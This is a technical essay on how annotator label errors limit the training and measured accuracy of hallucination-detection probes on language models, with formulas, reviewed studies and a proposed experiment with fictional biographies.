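Running the web-search pipeline on the 157 ChatGPT biographies behind HalluEntity would give a first estimate of its recall for about $110, at $0.70 per answer. People have already checked every atomic fact in these biographies, including ones that an automatic annotator might skip. The estimate would be rough because the human labels cover only biographies and depend on Wikipedia, but it would include organic errors that the pipeline missed.

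## What wrong labels do to the trained probe and to its measured score

A wrong label in the training data pushes the probe's weights in the wrong direction. If the wrong label is in the test data, the probe doesn't change, but a correct score is counted as a mistake or a mistake is counted as correct. Obeso and colleagues label both sets with the same pipeline, and they warn that its errors limit what training can achieve and how reliable the test scores are.

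The effect of wrong labels also depends on which details get them. Random label noise is equally likely to affect any detail, while systematic label noise affects predictable kinds of detail, such as true facts that few web pages mention. Random noise in the test labels makes a good probe look worse than it is, but systematic noise can make it look better than it is.

### A formula for random errors in the test labels

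Suppose a share a of the entities labelled "hallucinated" are actually true, and a share b of those labelled "supported" are actually false. Suppose also that the errors are random, so a true entity wrongly labelled "hallucinated" scores like any other true entity. A is the probe's true AUC. The measured AUC is the chance that an entity labelled "hallucinated" outscores one labelled "supported". Four kinds of pair contribute to the measured AUC, because each of the two labels can be right or wrong.

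| Entity labelled "hallucinated" | Entity labelled "supported" | Share of pairs | Chance that the "hallucinated" one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| False | False | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| True | True | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| True | False | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2

With A = 0.95, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the measured AUC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.15, or about 0.82. A perfect probe, with A = 1, has a measured AUC of only 1 − (a + b)/2, which is 0.85 for the same a and b. A probe that guesses at random still has a measured AUC of 0.5.

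Random label errors don't change which of two probes scores higher, as long as a + b is below 1 and both are evaluated on the same labels. But the errors do shrink the measured gap between the probes. In this example, a true difference of 0.10 would be measured as 0.07.

### The web-search probes score above their ceiling

In the audit with planted errors, Claude flagged 15.8% of the true entities it extracted and accepted none of the false ones, so b is about 0. Errors it failed to extract don't affect the AUC on long answers, because Obeso and colleagues score only annotated spans. The value of a then depends on how many of the extracted entities are false.

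The table gives the highest scores a perfect probe could reach. Under the same assumptions, the ceiling for R@0.1 is 1 − 0.9a, because the probe catches every false entity but flags only 10% of the true ones labeled "hallucinated". All of these figures were calculated from the audit, not measured.

| Entities that are false | Entities labelled "hallucinated" | a | Highest AUC | Highest R@0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
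| 10% | 24% | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 37% | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 49% | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 58% | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

If a quarter of the entities were false, no probe could score above 0.84. But on Llama-3.3-70B, the probe with adapters scored 0.90 on LongFact and 0.93 on LongFact++, and even the linear probe scored 0.87 and 0.89. The probe with adapters also exceeded the ceiling for R@0.1, scoring 0.72 and 0.78. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong.

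More of the entities may be false. If 40% were false, only a perfect probe would have a measured AUC of 0.90. A probe with a true AUC of 0.95 would have a measured AUC of 0.90 only if nearly 60% were false, and Claude would then have labelled about 65% of the entities "hallucinated". Counting the published labels would show whether it did. In the data of Prasad and colleagues, which used a different target model and annotator, the share was 34.5% under the same merged definition. A high error rate alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the scores.

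Claude may also raise fewer false alarms on a model's own answers than it did in the audit. With 25% of entities false, a perfect probe could have a measured AUC of 0.90 if the false alarm rate were about 8%, half the audited figure. For a probe with a true AUC of 0.95 to get the same measured score, the rate would have to be about 4%. Some of the audit's false alarms may have been correct flags, which would make the true rate lower, but the harder details in real answers should push it up.

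The third possibility is the most worrying one for users. The errors may be systematic, and the probe may have learned them. When b is 0, the measured AUC is

(1 − a) × A′ + a × q

Here A′ is the chance that a false entity outscores a true one that the annotator accepted, and q is the chance that a wrongly flagged true entity outscores an accepted true one. If the annotator's errors are random, q is 0.5. It is higher if the wrongly flagged entities share a property that the hidden states reflect, such as obscurity.

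In the extreme case, the probe gives the 15.8% of true entities that the annotator wrongly flags the same scores as false entities. A′, q and the measured AUC are then all 0.90. The probe does no better than chance at separating those true entities from false ones, so its true AUC is 0.842 × 0.90 + 0.158 × 0.5, or 0.84, which is 0.06 below the measured value.

Random errors of the same size instead lower the measured score. With a = 0.32, a measured AUC of 0.80 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.94. A user therefore can't judge how good the probe is from the measured score without some idea of what kind of errors the labels contain.

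### A test with several kinds of wrong labels

Chen and colleagues measured how different kinds of wrong test labels change a detector's score. Their TRIVIA+ benchmark includes four noisy versions of its human-checked labels.

- The judge's labels come from a language model, which was right on 74.9% of the answers.
- "Dissenting worker" labels take one or more human annotators and restore their votes wherever the majority overruled them.
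- "Dissenting label" noise replaces final labels at random with a vote that disagreed.
- Random flips reverse labels without regard to content.

The last three sets contain 15% wrong labels. The table gives F1 for two detectors, a few-shot judge prompted with clean labels and a Mistral-7B detector fine-tuned on clean labels. The few-shot judge is the same language model that produced the judge's labels, with three worked examples added to its prompt.

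| Test labels | Few-shot judge, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| From the judge | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.620 |

The few-shot judge scores very well against the judge's labels because it repeats most of the judge's mistakes. Judged by those labels alone, it seems far better than the fine-tuned detector, but the two are nearly equal.

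The fine-tuned detector's F1 was also slightly higher when measured against the judge's labels, although its accuracy fell from 0.727 to 0.685. The judge flags about 47% of the answers as unfaithful, but only 35% actually are, and F1 tends to be higher when the class it measures is more common.

Random flips lowered the scores, as the theory predicts. After 15% of the labels are flipped, a judge that is right on 74.9% of the answers should agree with 0.7 × 74.9% + 15%, or 67.4%, of the labels. Chen and colleagues measured 66.4%. Disagreements between human annotators lowered the scores less, especially when the wrong labels came from particular workers. Chen and colleagues suggest that these errors fall on hard cases, where the detectors were already making mistakes in both directions.

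### What a second annotator can show

When Obeso and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4's labels on 224 test answers with labels from Claude Opus 4, the measured AUC rose by 0.013 for the Llama-3.1-8B probe and by 0.008 for the Llama-3.3-70B probe.

The probes scored slightly higher against Opus 4's labels, which is good evidence that they hadn't mostly learned mistakes peculiar to Sonnet 4. If they had, their scores should have dropped. The rise might also mean that Opus 4's labels are slightly more accurate. Under the random-noise formula, for a probe with a true AUC of about 0.95, a rise of 0.013 corresponds to a fall of about 0.03 in a + b.

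The test can't detect mistakes that the two annotators share. For example, a probe that has learned to flag true details missing from the web could score well against either set of labels. Obeso and colleagues report only the AUCs, so the result doesn't show how many labels changed, or which annotator was right when they disagreed.

Human labels provide a stronger test. In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to score short answers from the probability of each token, the entropy of the model's predictions, and the hidden states. The target model produced the training labels by comparing each of its answers with a stored answer in three rounds, and the majority verdict became the label.

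Three people then labelled 300 answers, and Tong and colleagues dropped 16 that were ambiguous. The automatic labels matched the human ones on 94.0% of the remaining answers, and a separate judge, Qwen3.5, matched on 91.9%. Against the human labels, HaluNet's AUC was 0.874, and the best score that needed no training labels reached 0.785. A detector trained on a model's judgements can learn to detect errors that people also recognise. But the automatic annotator had a stored answer for every question, so it probably made fewer and less systematic errors than one that has to search.

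Tong and colleagues also report that the two judges agreed on 71.7% of the 300 answers. This must be a misprint, because two judges that each match people as often as these do have to agree on at least 81%. The reported agreement coefficient, 0.714, is consistent with about 86% agreement.

### Why random errors in training do less harm

Random errors in training labels weaken the signal without changing its direction. Suppose an annotator flips each label with probability e. A detail that has a chance p of being false then gets the label 1 with probability

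e + (1 − 2e) × p

If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong (e = 0.2), details that have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being false get the label 1 26%, 50% and 74% of the time, respectively. The ideal probe's scores are therefore closer together but in the same order, so a probe trained on enough data would have the same AUC as one trained on correct labels.

However, the probe needs more data because wrong labels shrink the differences it has to detect. As a rough rule, it needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much, where e is the fraction of wrong labels. That is about 2.8 times for 20% wrong labels, 6.3 times for 30% and 25 times for 40%.

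A linear probe is well suited to averaging out random label errors because it has few parameters (4,097 on Llama-3.1-8B). If the 22,000 long answers in the training data had only 20 annotated entities each, there would be more than 100 labelled entities per parameter. The probe therefore has little capacity to memorise individual mistakes, and unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out.

Systematic errors don't cancel, because they push the probe's weights in the same direction each time. In the table's invented example, the annotator wrongly flags 15.8% of the true details overall, either at random or mostly when a detail is poorly documented.

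| True details | Share of all true details | Wrongly flagged, random errors | Wrongly flagged, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 70% | 15.8% | 2% |
| Poorly documented | 30% | 15.8% | 48% |

If the label errors are random, the best score for any plainly true detail is 0.158, so a threshold of 0.4 would rarely flag one. If the errors are systematic and the hidden state encodes how well documented a detail is, the best score for a poorly documented true detail is 0.48, so the same threshold would flag all of them. More data would only bring the probe's scores for these details closer to 0.48.

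A linear probe's low capacity does not prevent it from giving unfamiliar names a higher score, because that takes only one direction in the model's activations that reflects whether the model recognises a name.

Probes with adapters have many more weights, so they could fit the annotator's habits more closely. Obeso and colleagues' results don't show clearly whether they do. On Llama-3.3-70B, adapters raised the AUC by 0.04 on LongFact, where probes are scored against Claude's labels, but by only 0.01 on MATH, where they are scored against known correct answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 0.04 on both.

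### Experiments with deliberately wrong training labels

Tong and colleagues flipped some of HaluNet's training labels at random. They ran each noisy setting three times on answers that Llama-3-8B gave to SQuAD questions without seeing the passage.

| Training labels flipped | AUC | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.827 | One run only |
| 5% | 0.818 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.824 | 0.002 |
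| 20% | 0.819 | 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.791 | 0.025 |

The AUC was nearly the same up to 20% label noise and fell noticeably at 30%, where the runs also differed more from each other. We would expect this if random noise mainly increases the amount of data needed. The differences between 0% and 20% are too small to interpret, because the runs at 5% alone varied by more and the 0% setting had only one run. Even the "0%" labels contain the judge's own errors.

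Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, describe a detector that seems much more robust to wrong labels. It pools the token entropies of answers labelled correct into a reference distribution, then scores a new answer by where its average and highest entropy fall in that distribution. They flipped up to half of the labels used to build the reference, across ten models and eight question sets. The median AUC was 0.6531 with clean labels and 0.6530 with half of them flipped.

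The detector is robust to wrong labels because it barely uses them. The labels only determine which answers go into the reference distribution, and correct and hallucinated answers have very similar token entropies. With any reference distribution, an answer with higher entropy gets an equal or higher score, so the labels can hardly change the order of the answers. A version that uses no labels also scored 0.6531. Villani and colleagues conclude that users can calibrate the method with labels from an imperfect language model. That is reasonable for this method, but the result doesn't carry over to probes. A probe learns its weights from the labels, so both correct and wrong labels affect it more.

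Of these groups, only Chen and colleagues compared random errors with realistic ones. They fine-tuned their Mistral-7B detector on each noisy version of the TRIVIA+ training labels and tested it on clean labels.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| From the judge | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |

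Every kind of noise lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.03. The paper's introduction reports that content-dependent noise significantly hinders detection, unlike random noise, but the later discussion of this experiment reports no significant difference between the two. The F1 scores support the later statement, since random flips lowered F1 slightly more than the other kinds of noise did.

Accuracy shows the opposite pattern. Random flips left it unchanged, while the three kinds of noise that depend on the content lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04. These differences are small, and Chen and colleagues chose the detector's threshold to maximise F1, which can move accuracy in either direction. The experiment shows that label noise harms this detector, but the evidence is too weak to rank the kinds of noise.

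The introduction's claim also has an earlier source, a 2022 text classification study by Zhu and others that Chen and colleagues cite. In that study, the language model BERT coped well with random label errors but was quite vulnerable to errors from weak supervision. No similar experiment exists for linear probes on long answers, where the annotator's mistakes are probably the most systematic.

### A detector that beats most of its annotators

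A detector can end up more accurate than the annotators who labeled its training data if training averages out their random mistakes. Min, Pang and colleagues found this with TokenHD, their detector for errors in mathematical solutions. The table gives token-level F1, out of 100, on solutions that contain errors, with reference labels from GPT-5 and o3.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
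|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 64 | 61 | 64 | 65 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 65 | 64 | 69 | 68 |
| o4-mini (best critic) | 71 | 68 | 76 | 70 |
| Best of the other three critics | 55 | 51 | 56 | 53 |

Both versions of the detector beat three of the four critics on every test set, but neither beat o4-mini. Part of the smaller version's advantage came with more false alarms. In solutions without errors, it left 89% to 95% of the tokens unmarked, compared with 97% or more for the critics.

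The larger detector has a higher AUC (0.87 to 0.90) than all four critics, including o4-mini. AUC puts the critics at a disadvantage because they only mark tokens or leave them unmarked, while the detector can rank them. F1 is fairer to the critics, but the reference labels may favour o4-mini, which comes from the same company as GPT-5 and o3 and could share some of their mistakes.

The detector's success depended heavily on how Min, Pang and colleagues combined the labels. The learned weights favoured the critics that agreed most with GPT-5 and o3, so the combined labels were much better than the weaker critics' labels. Measured the same way, the combined labels had an F1 of 78, compared with 64 to 69 for the larger detector, so the detector recovered only part of what was in its training data.

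More labels of the same kind would probably not close this gap, because the gains slowed sharply after the detector was trained on about half of the training set. A larger base model, with 14 billion parameters, scored about 2 points higher on MATH-500. At this point the detector's ability seems to limit its performance at least as much as random label errors do.

### Which remedies are worth the cost

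Repeated checks remove mistakes that vary from run to run. Suppose an annotator wrongly flags the same 8% of true details in every run, plus a random 8.5% of the rest. A single run then flags 15.8% of true details. If a flag counts only when two runs agree, as in the labels of Prasad and colleagues, the rate falls to 8.7%. Requiring more runs to agree can lower it only to 8%.

For training data, it may be better to spend the money on checking more answers once than on checking each answer several times. If 20% of the labels are randomly wrong, training needs about 2.8 times as much data as it would with clean labels. Taking the majority of three checks lowers the error rate to 10.4% and the factor to 1.6, but each label then costs three times as much. Annotation therefore costs 4.8 units in total, compared with 2.8 for single checks. This leaves out the cost of generating the extra answers,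 which is small compared with the cost of web search.

Adding answers to the test set, however, doesn't raise the ceiling on the measured score. With a = 0.32, the ceiling is 0.84 whether the test set contains a thousand entities or a million. Repeated checks are therefore most useful for the test set, which is also smaller and cheaper to recheck.

Combining several annotators can also remove some systematic errors if the annotators make different ones. In TokenHD, labels from weighted critics trained a better detector than labels from o4-mini alone. The weights matter because the weaker critics made the labels worse under a plain average. For web-search labels, annotators from different companies with different search tools would be more useful than two versions of Claude.

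Noise-tolerant losses add little computation, but they handle systematic label errors poorly. Soft bootstrapping moves each training target towards the probe's current prediction, so it reinforces any systematic mistake the probe has already learned. Reverse cross-entropy limits the influence of labels to which the probe assigns very low probability, but once the probe has learned the mistake, it no longer assigns low probability to the wrong labels. In the study that Chen and colleagues cite, methods for handling noise sometimes made BERT perform worse.

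Srey and colleagues used both techniques to train a network on a model's stated confidence instead of the truth, and the effect on accuracy varied greatly by subject. On biomedical answers, accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 72.9% for the same network trained on true labels. On science answers, it was 70.0%, compared with 81.5%. On finance answers, it was slightly higher with the confidence labels, at 78.8% compared with 77.3%. The individual figures are rough because there were only about 760 test answers across five subjects. But a gap that is large in some subjects and absent in others suggests systematic errors that the loss did not remove.

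A small set of human-checked entities gives the most value for its price when it is used for testing. If 25% of entities are false, finding 200 false ones would mean checking about 800. At the price paid for checking the FActScore biographies, about $4 for 35 facts, that would cost around $90 per annotator. The set would be large enough to measure an AUC of 0.90 to within about 0.03, if the entities came from different answers.

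The same 800 checks would show whether a probe has learned the annotator's mistakes. Some true entities would carry the label "hallucinated". If the probe scores them like other true entities, the errors are effectively random, and the formula can correct the AUC on a much larger, automatically labeled test set. If it scores them like false entities, the measured AUC is too high, and more labels from the same annotator won't help.

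## What the annotator cannot know

Repeated checks don't help when the evidence isn't on the web or the web is wrong. Obeso and colleagues list failed searches among the sources of noise in their labels. The target model also has gaps in its knowledge, and a probe can use only what the model's hidden states contain. The annotator's gaps and the model's gaps both limit a probe, and the published experiments don't clearly separate their effects.

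### Truth, evidence and what the model has learned

The table extends the invented biography of the composer Marta Ellingsen. It follows Obeso and colleagues' rule, which assigns the label 1 to every detail the annotator can't confirm.

| Detail in the answer | What a search finds | What the target model has learned | Label | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in Bergen (true) | An obituary that agrees | The fact | 0 | Yes |
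| First symphony performed in 1952 (true) | A newspaper report that agrees | Nothing, so it guessed | 0 | Yes |
| Studied with Per Dahl (true) | Nothing | The fact, from a printed memoir in its training data | 1 | No |
| Had a brother named Lars (true) | Nothing | Nothing, so it guessed | 1 | No |
| Began composing in 1931 (false) | An obituary that gives 1934 | The right year, but it wrote the wrong one | 1 | Yes |
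| Won a prize in Malmö (false) | Nothing | Nothing, so it guessed | 1 | Yes, by default |
| Born in 1908 (false) | Dozens of pages that copy the same mistake | The mistake | 0 | No |

The three wrong labels have different effects. The label for Lars does little harm. The hidden state at a lucky guess probably looks like the hidden state at a failed one, and most guesses of this kind fail, so a good probe should give the name a high score anyway.

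The label for Per Dahl is more harmful. The hidden state there should resemble the hidden states at other facts the model has learned, but training pushes the probe's score up. A probe can fit such labels only by using some other property these details share, such as how rarely people write about them. Such labels are probably uncommon when the target model has eight billion parameters and the annotator searches the web, and more common for larger target models.

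The label for 1908 trains the probe to accept the mistake, and on a test set from the same annotator that would count as a success. The audit with planted errors can't measure how often this happens. Claude accepted none of the planted errors it checked, but those errors were new and had not had years to spread across web pages.

### Missing evidence is not always evidence of an error

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* explicitly tells its automatic judge not to treat a detail as contradicted just because the reference answer omits it. A specific detail counts as a hallucination only if it is false, and a vague wrong answer doesn't count at all.

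However, a failed search can be strong evidence that a detail is false if the search would usually find a real one. Suppose that 30% of the details in an answer are false and that a search never finds a page supporting a false one. If the details are citations and the search finds 98% of real papers, then 96% of the citations it can't find are false. If the details are the teachers of minor composers and the search finds only 40% of the real ones, then only 42% of the names it can't find are false.

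An annotation form for medical answers in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) has separate options for text that the evidence shows is wrong, text that the lack of evidence suggests is fabricated, text that is fully correct, and text that annotators found nothing to verify or refute. Obeso and colleagues' merged label covers all of these except fully correct text.

The share of unverifiable claims depends on the questions. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) counts these claims separately from hallucinated ones when checking answers to TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. Of 85,022 claims, 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 were unverifiable. Counting both as hallucinated would raise the hallucination rate from 6.5% to 9.1%. For Prasad and colleagues' long answers, it adds about 12 percentage points.

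### Three ways to treat unsettled details

Details that the annotator can neither confirm nor contradict can be labeled hallucinated, labeled correct, or left out of training. An invented example helps compare these options. Of 100 well-documented details, 90 are true. The annotator's search confirms 88 of those, contradicts 9 of the 10 false ones, and leaves 3 details unsettled. Of 100 obscure details, 50 are true. The search confirms 20 of those, contradicts 10 of the false ones, and leaves 70 unsettled.

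The table shows the share of training details labeled 1. If the hidden state reflected only how obscure a detail is, that share would also be the best score for the probe to give.

| Treatment of unsettled details | Well documented | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Count as hallucinated | 12% | 80% |
| Count as correct | 9% | 10% |
| Leave out | 9% | 33% |
| Share that is actually false | 10% | 50% |

The choice of how to label unsettled details hardly matters when the details are well documented. When they are obscure, merging them with false details trains the probe to treat obscure details as false, and counting them as correct trains it to miss invented ones. Leaving them out makes the probe's score too low, because in this example a search confirms a true detail more easily than it refutes a false one.

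A soft label would fit the unsettled details better. If people checked a sample of them using libraries, archives and paid databases, they would find about 57% false (40 of 70). Giving every unsettled detail the label 0.57 would bring the average for obscure details back to 50%. The probe still couldn't separate true obscure details from false ones unless the hidden states differed, but its scores would no longer depend on what happens to be online.

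Prasad and colleagues say their classification probe predicts whether a span is "Not Supported". This leaves unclear whether the unsettled spans count as correct or are left out. If they count as correct, they make up 15% of the correct examples. Gemini grades its confidence in each verdict as high, medium or low. These grades could provide soft labels, but the training procedure that Prasad and colleagues describe doesn't use them.

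In their evaluation, when the probe flags a span that matches no "Not Supported" label, a judge with web search checks the span again, and the flag counts as correct if the judge finds the span unsupported. The judge doesn't recheck details that the probe leaves unflagged. The extra step can therefore raise the measured precision but can't lower it.

*JointCQ* (2025), which checks claims against retrieved documents, reports results only on the verifiable part of the ANAH dataset. This avoids penalising a detector for statements that nobody could settle, but it also leaves out the obscure subjects on which models often make things up. *JointCQ* doesn't test probes, and there doesn't seem to be a published comparison of probes trained with and without the unsettled class.

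### Judges that search only when unsure

An annotator also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a language model first judges an answer from memory and receives an uncertainty score. If the score is at or below a threshold t₁, the verdict stands. Otherwise the model reads web search results and judges again, abstaining if its uncertainty is above a second threshold t₂.

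Badshah and colleagues choose the thresholds using questions whose answers they already have. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts and the mistakes among them, then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to allow for small samples. For example, if 30 of 400 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 7.5%, and the 95% upper bound is about 10%. They pick the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this bound below a chosen limit.

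The method was tested with judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of short questions. It kept errors within the limit, and the judges settled many more answers by searching than from memory. With an error limit of 20%, the largest judge settled about 45% of the TriviaQA answers without a search, so the method would also reduce annotation costs.

The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Because the method tries many pairs and keeps the best, Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

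A low average error rate is not enough for probe labels, because the errors may be concentrated on obscure subjects. Suppose 90% of the judge's accepted verdicts concern well-documented subjects and 5% of those are wrong, while the other 10% concern obscure subjects and half of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 9.5%, which would meet a limit of 10%. A researcher would therefore have to choose separate thresholds for obscure subjects, using obscure facts with known answers. The judge would also accept some widely copied mistakes from memory, without searching. And someone would have to decide how to treat the details on which the judge abstained.

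### Truth or the model's own beliefs

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that labels based on facts about the world are poor proxies for what a model has learned. Their example is the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that it is false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau in training. A probe trained on the label "false" would then reflect the researcher's knowledge instead of the model's.

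Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three classes relative to the model's knowledge K. A statement φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold, false if P(not φ | K) reaches a threshold, and neither if both fall short. A probe with two labels has to classify "neither" statements as true or false, and often does so with high confidence. A score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't decode the hidden state.

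Researchers built datasets of true, false and "neither" statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. The "neither" statements use made-up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 open models, a three-class probe found a signal for "neither" that differed from the signals for true and false. This suggests that hidden states can show when a model has learned nothing about a subject. But made-up names like these are an easy case, because a model that invents a scientist usually picks an ordinary name.

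Their "neither" class differs from the annotator's "Insufficient Information". The annotator would be unable to settle the name Per Dahl, though it would be true for the model. The annotator would confirm the first performance in 1952, but it would be "neither" for the model.

A reader who wants to avoid errors needs labels that track truth. If the target model has wrongly learned that Ellingsen was born in 1908, a belief label marks the year as correct, and a probe trained on such labels would not flag the error. Consistency labels also miss errors like this, which the model repeats in every sample. Truth labels are useful even when the model has learned nothing about a subject. If 80% of what it writes about unfamiliar towns is wrong, truth labels teach the probe to score those details at about 0.8, whereas there is no belief to label.

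The objection is stronger when someone wants to know whether a model wrote something it had learned was false, as with Ellingsen's "1931". An honest mistake would get the same label from a web search. Kossen and colleagues' results also give some support to labels based on the model itself, because their probes trained on semantic entropy worked better on new question sets than probes trained on correctness.

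Prasad and colleagues describe their probe's score as the model's belief about whether a claim is factual, and report that the scores are well calibrated. Calibration here means that among spans with a score of 0.8, Gemini labeled about 80% "Not Supported". This shows that the scores match Gemini's labels, but not that they match the truth or the model's belief.

### Two explanations that fit the same labels

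Suppose the annotator would accept every true detail in the training set and reject every false one. A probe for truth and a probe for what the annotator would accept would then have the same loss, so training couldn't distinguish them. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a test set on which the two labels also agree.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem in September 2026 and called it perfect aliasing. The experiments use a game.

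1. The prompt gives a secret value, 0 or 1.
2. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the value.
3. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite.
4. The model answers with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigns their meanings on every trial.

On ally trials, the true value and the answer the game requires are the same, so a probe trained only on these trials could learn either. On rival trials they are opposites, so a probe's AUCs for the true value and the required answer add up to 1. Jayabahu trained some linear probes on ally trials alone and others on both kinds of trial, then tested how well they recovered the true value on new rival trials.

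| Target model | False answers to rivals | AUC, trained on ally trials | AUC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three training runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.006 means that the probe ranked almost every rival trial backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial recovered the truth perfectly, so the low AUC does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

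The ally-trained probes in the last two rows mostly followed the truth, although their training labels were just as ambiguous. The two models in those rows gave rivals the same value whatever the secret was, so about half of their answers were false. A probe trained on ambiguous labels can therefore still mostly follow the truth, but we can't tell from the labels whether it will.

Good results on held-out ally trials can't reveal it either. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same model and prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but their AUCs on rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

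The remedy is to train on cases where the two explanations disagree, labeled with the truth. Jayabahu's probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The result does show that a linear probe can still recover the true value.

### How far the result applies to hallucination labels

The argument about labels applies directly to hallucination probes, but the numbers from the game don't. The game's secret is in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it, while facts about a composer come from training. The game's answer is also a single letter. On rival trials, the true value and the required answer always differ, while an annotator with web search is usually right. A probe that had learned to predict what the annotator accepts instead of what is true would therefore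 still have a fairly high AUC against the truth, but it would fail on particular kinds of detail.

Hallucination labels are worse than the game in one respect. Jayabahu's ally trials don't favour either explanation, but a training set labelled by an annotator favours the wrong one. In some details, what is true differs from what the annotator accepts, and the label always matches what the annotator accepts.

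The remedy is also harder to apply to hallucination labels, because checking them requires a better source than the annotator has. Jayabahu sets the secret value and so can label every trial correctly. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand, covering both the fact-checking and the grading of the model's corrections. They repeated the verification with independent web searches, which can catch a careless verdict but can't confirm a true detail that is missing from the web.

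Obeso and colleagues' linear probes also work on mathematics problems, which is some evidence that they don't detect obscurity alone. They may be detecting the model's uncertainty. That would explain the results on mathematics and on long answers, but the probes would still raise false alarms on true details that the model is unsure about.

### What the probed model knows

Obeso and colleagues found signs of the other limit when they tested probes on text from other models. They trained a probe with adapters for each of five models, then ran each model on the other models' answers. The AUCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own answers. A probe can therefore check text that a different model wrote, although running a second model over the text takes extra compute.

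Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and every probe did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model writes true details that a smaller one hasn't learned, so the smaller model's probe can't recognise them as true.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of larger models may also come from having more adapter weights, since they used the same settings for every model. Llama-3.3-70B is twice as wide as Llama-3.1-8B and has two and a half times as many layers, so its adapters have roughly five times as many weights. The amount of training text may have differed too, since they collected four times as many long answers from each Llama model as from each of the others. Comparing linear probes, or adapters with equal numbers of weights, would be fairer.

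The annotator could instead be the reason hallucinations are harder to detect in larger models' text. Larger models tend to make fewer errors, so false alarms make up a larger share of the "hallucinated" labels, which lowers the highest AUC a probe can reach. Larger models may also write more true details that a search can't confirm. Either effect would produce the pattern that Obeso and colleagues found.

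The strong transfer between models is also ambiguous. Obeso and colleagues take it as a sign that the probes detect something about factuality that all the models share. But the five models were probably trained on much of the same web that Claude searches, so they would also have similar information about which details are widely documented, and the probes could be detecting that instead.

### Reusing labels for another model

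Labels from web search describe the text, so they stay valid when a different model reads it. Labels of one model's beliefs wouldn't, because another model may have different beliefs. Obeso and colleagues could therefore train a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled text with almost no loss of AUC, so researchers don't have to label new answers for each model.

In this experiment, a larger model, Mistral, read text from a smaller one, Llama, and had probably learned most of the facts that Llama got right. The reverse may work less well, because many details labeled 0 in a much stronger model's text will be unfamiliar to a small model. The probe would then learn that unfamiliar details are often true, which would make it worse at monitoring the small model's own answers, where unfamiliar details are more often invented.

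### An experiment that would separate the two limits

A researcher could control both what the target model has learned and what the annotator can look up by inventing the facts. They would write biographies of several hundred fictional people, so that every detail is true or false by construction. The target model would train on half of the biographies, and the annotator's search tool would index half, chosen so that a quarter of the people are covered by both, a quarter only by the training data, a quarter only by the search tool, and a quarter by neither.

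| | Annotator can find the biography | Annotator can't find it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has studied the person** | Both limits absent | Only the annotator's limit |
| **Model hasn't studied the person** | Only the model's limit | Both limits present |

The target model then processes new passages about all these people, with some details changed. One linear probe trains on the annotator's labels and another on the correct labels, and both are tested against the correct labels for people who weren't in the probes' training text.

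The probe trained on correct labels shows how much the target model's missing knowledge limits detection. If its AUC is 0.95 for people in the model's training data and 0.55 for others, the missing knowledge accounts for the difference. The annotator's limit can be measured with the probe trained on its labels. If that probe gives high scores to true details that were in the model's training data but that the annotator couldn't find, it has learned to treat missing evidence as a sign of falsehood. Repeating the experiment with target models of several sizes would show which limit matters more as models grow.

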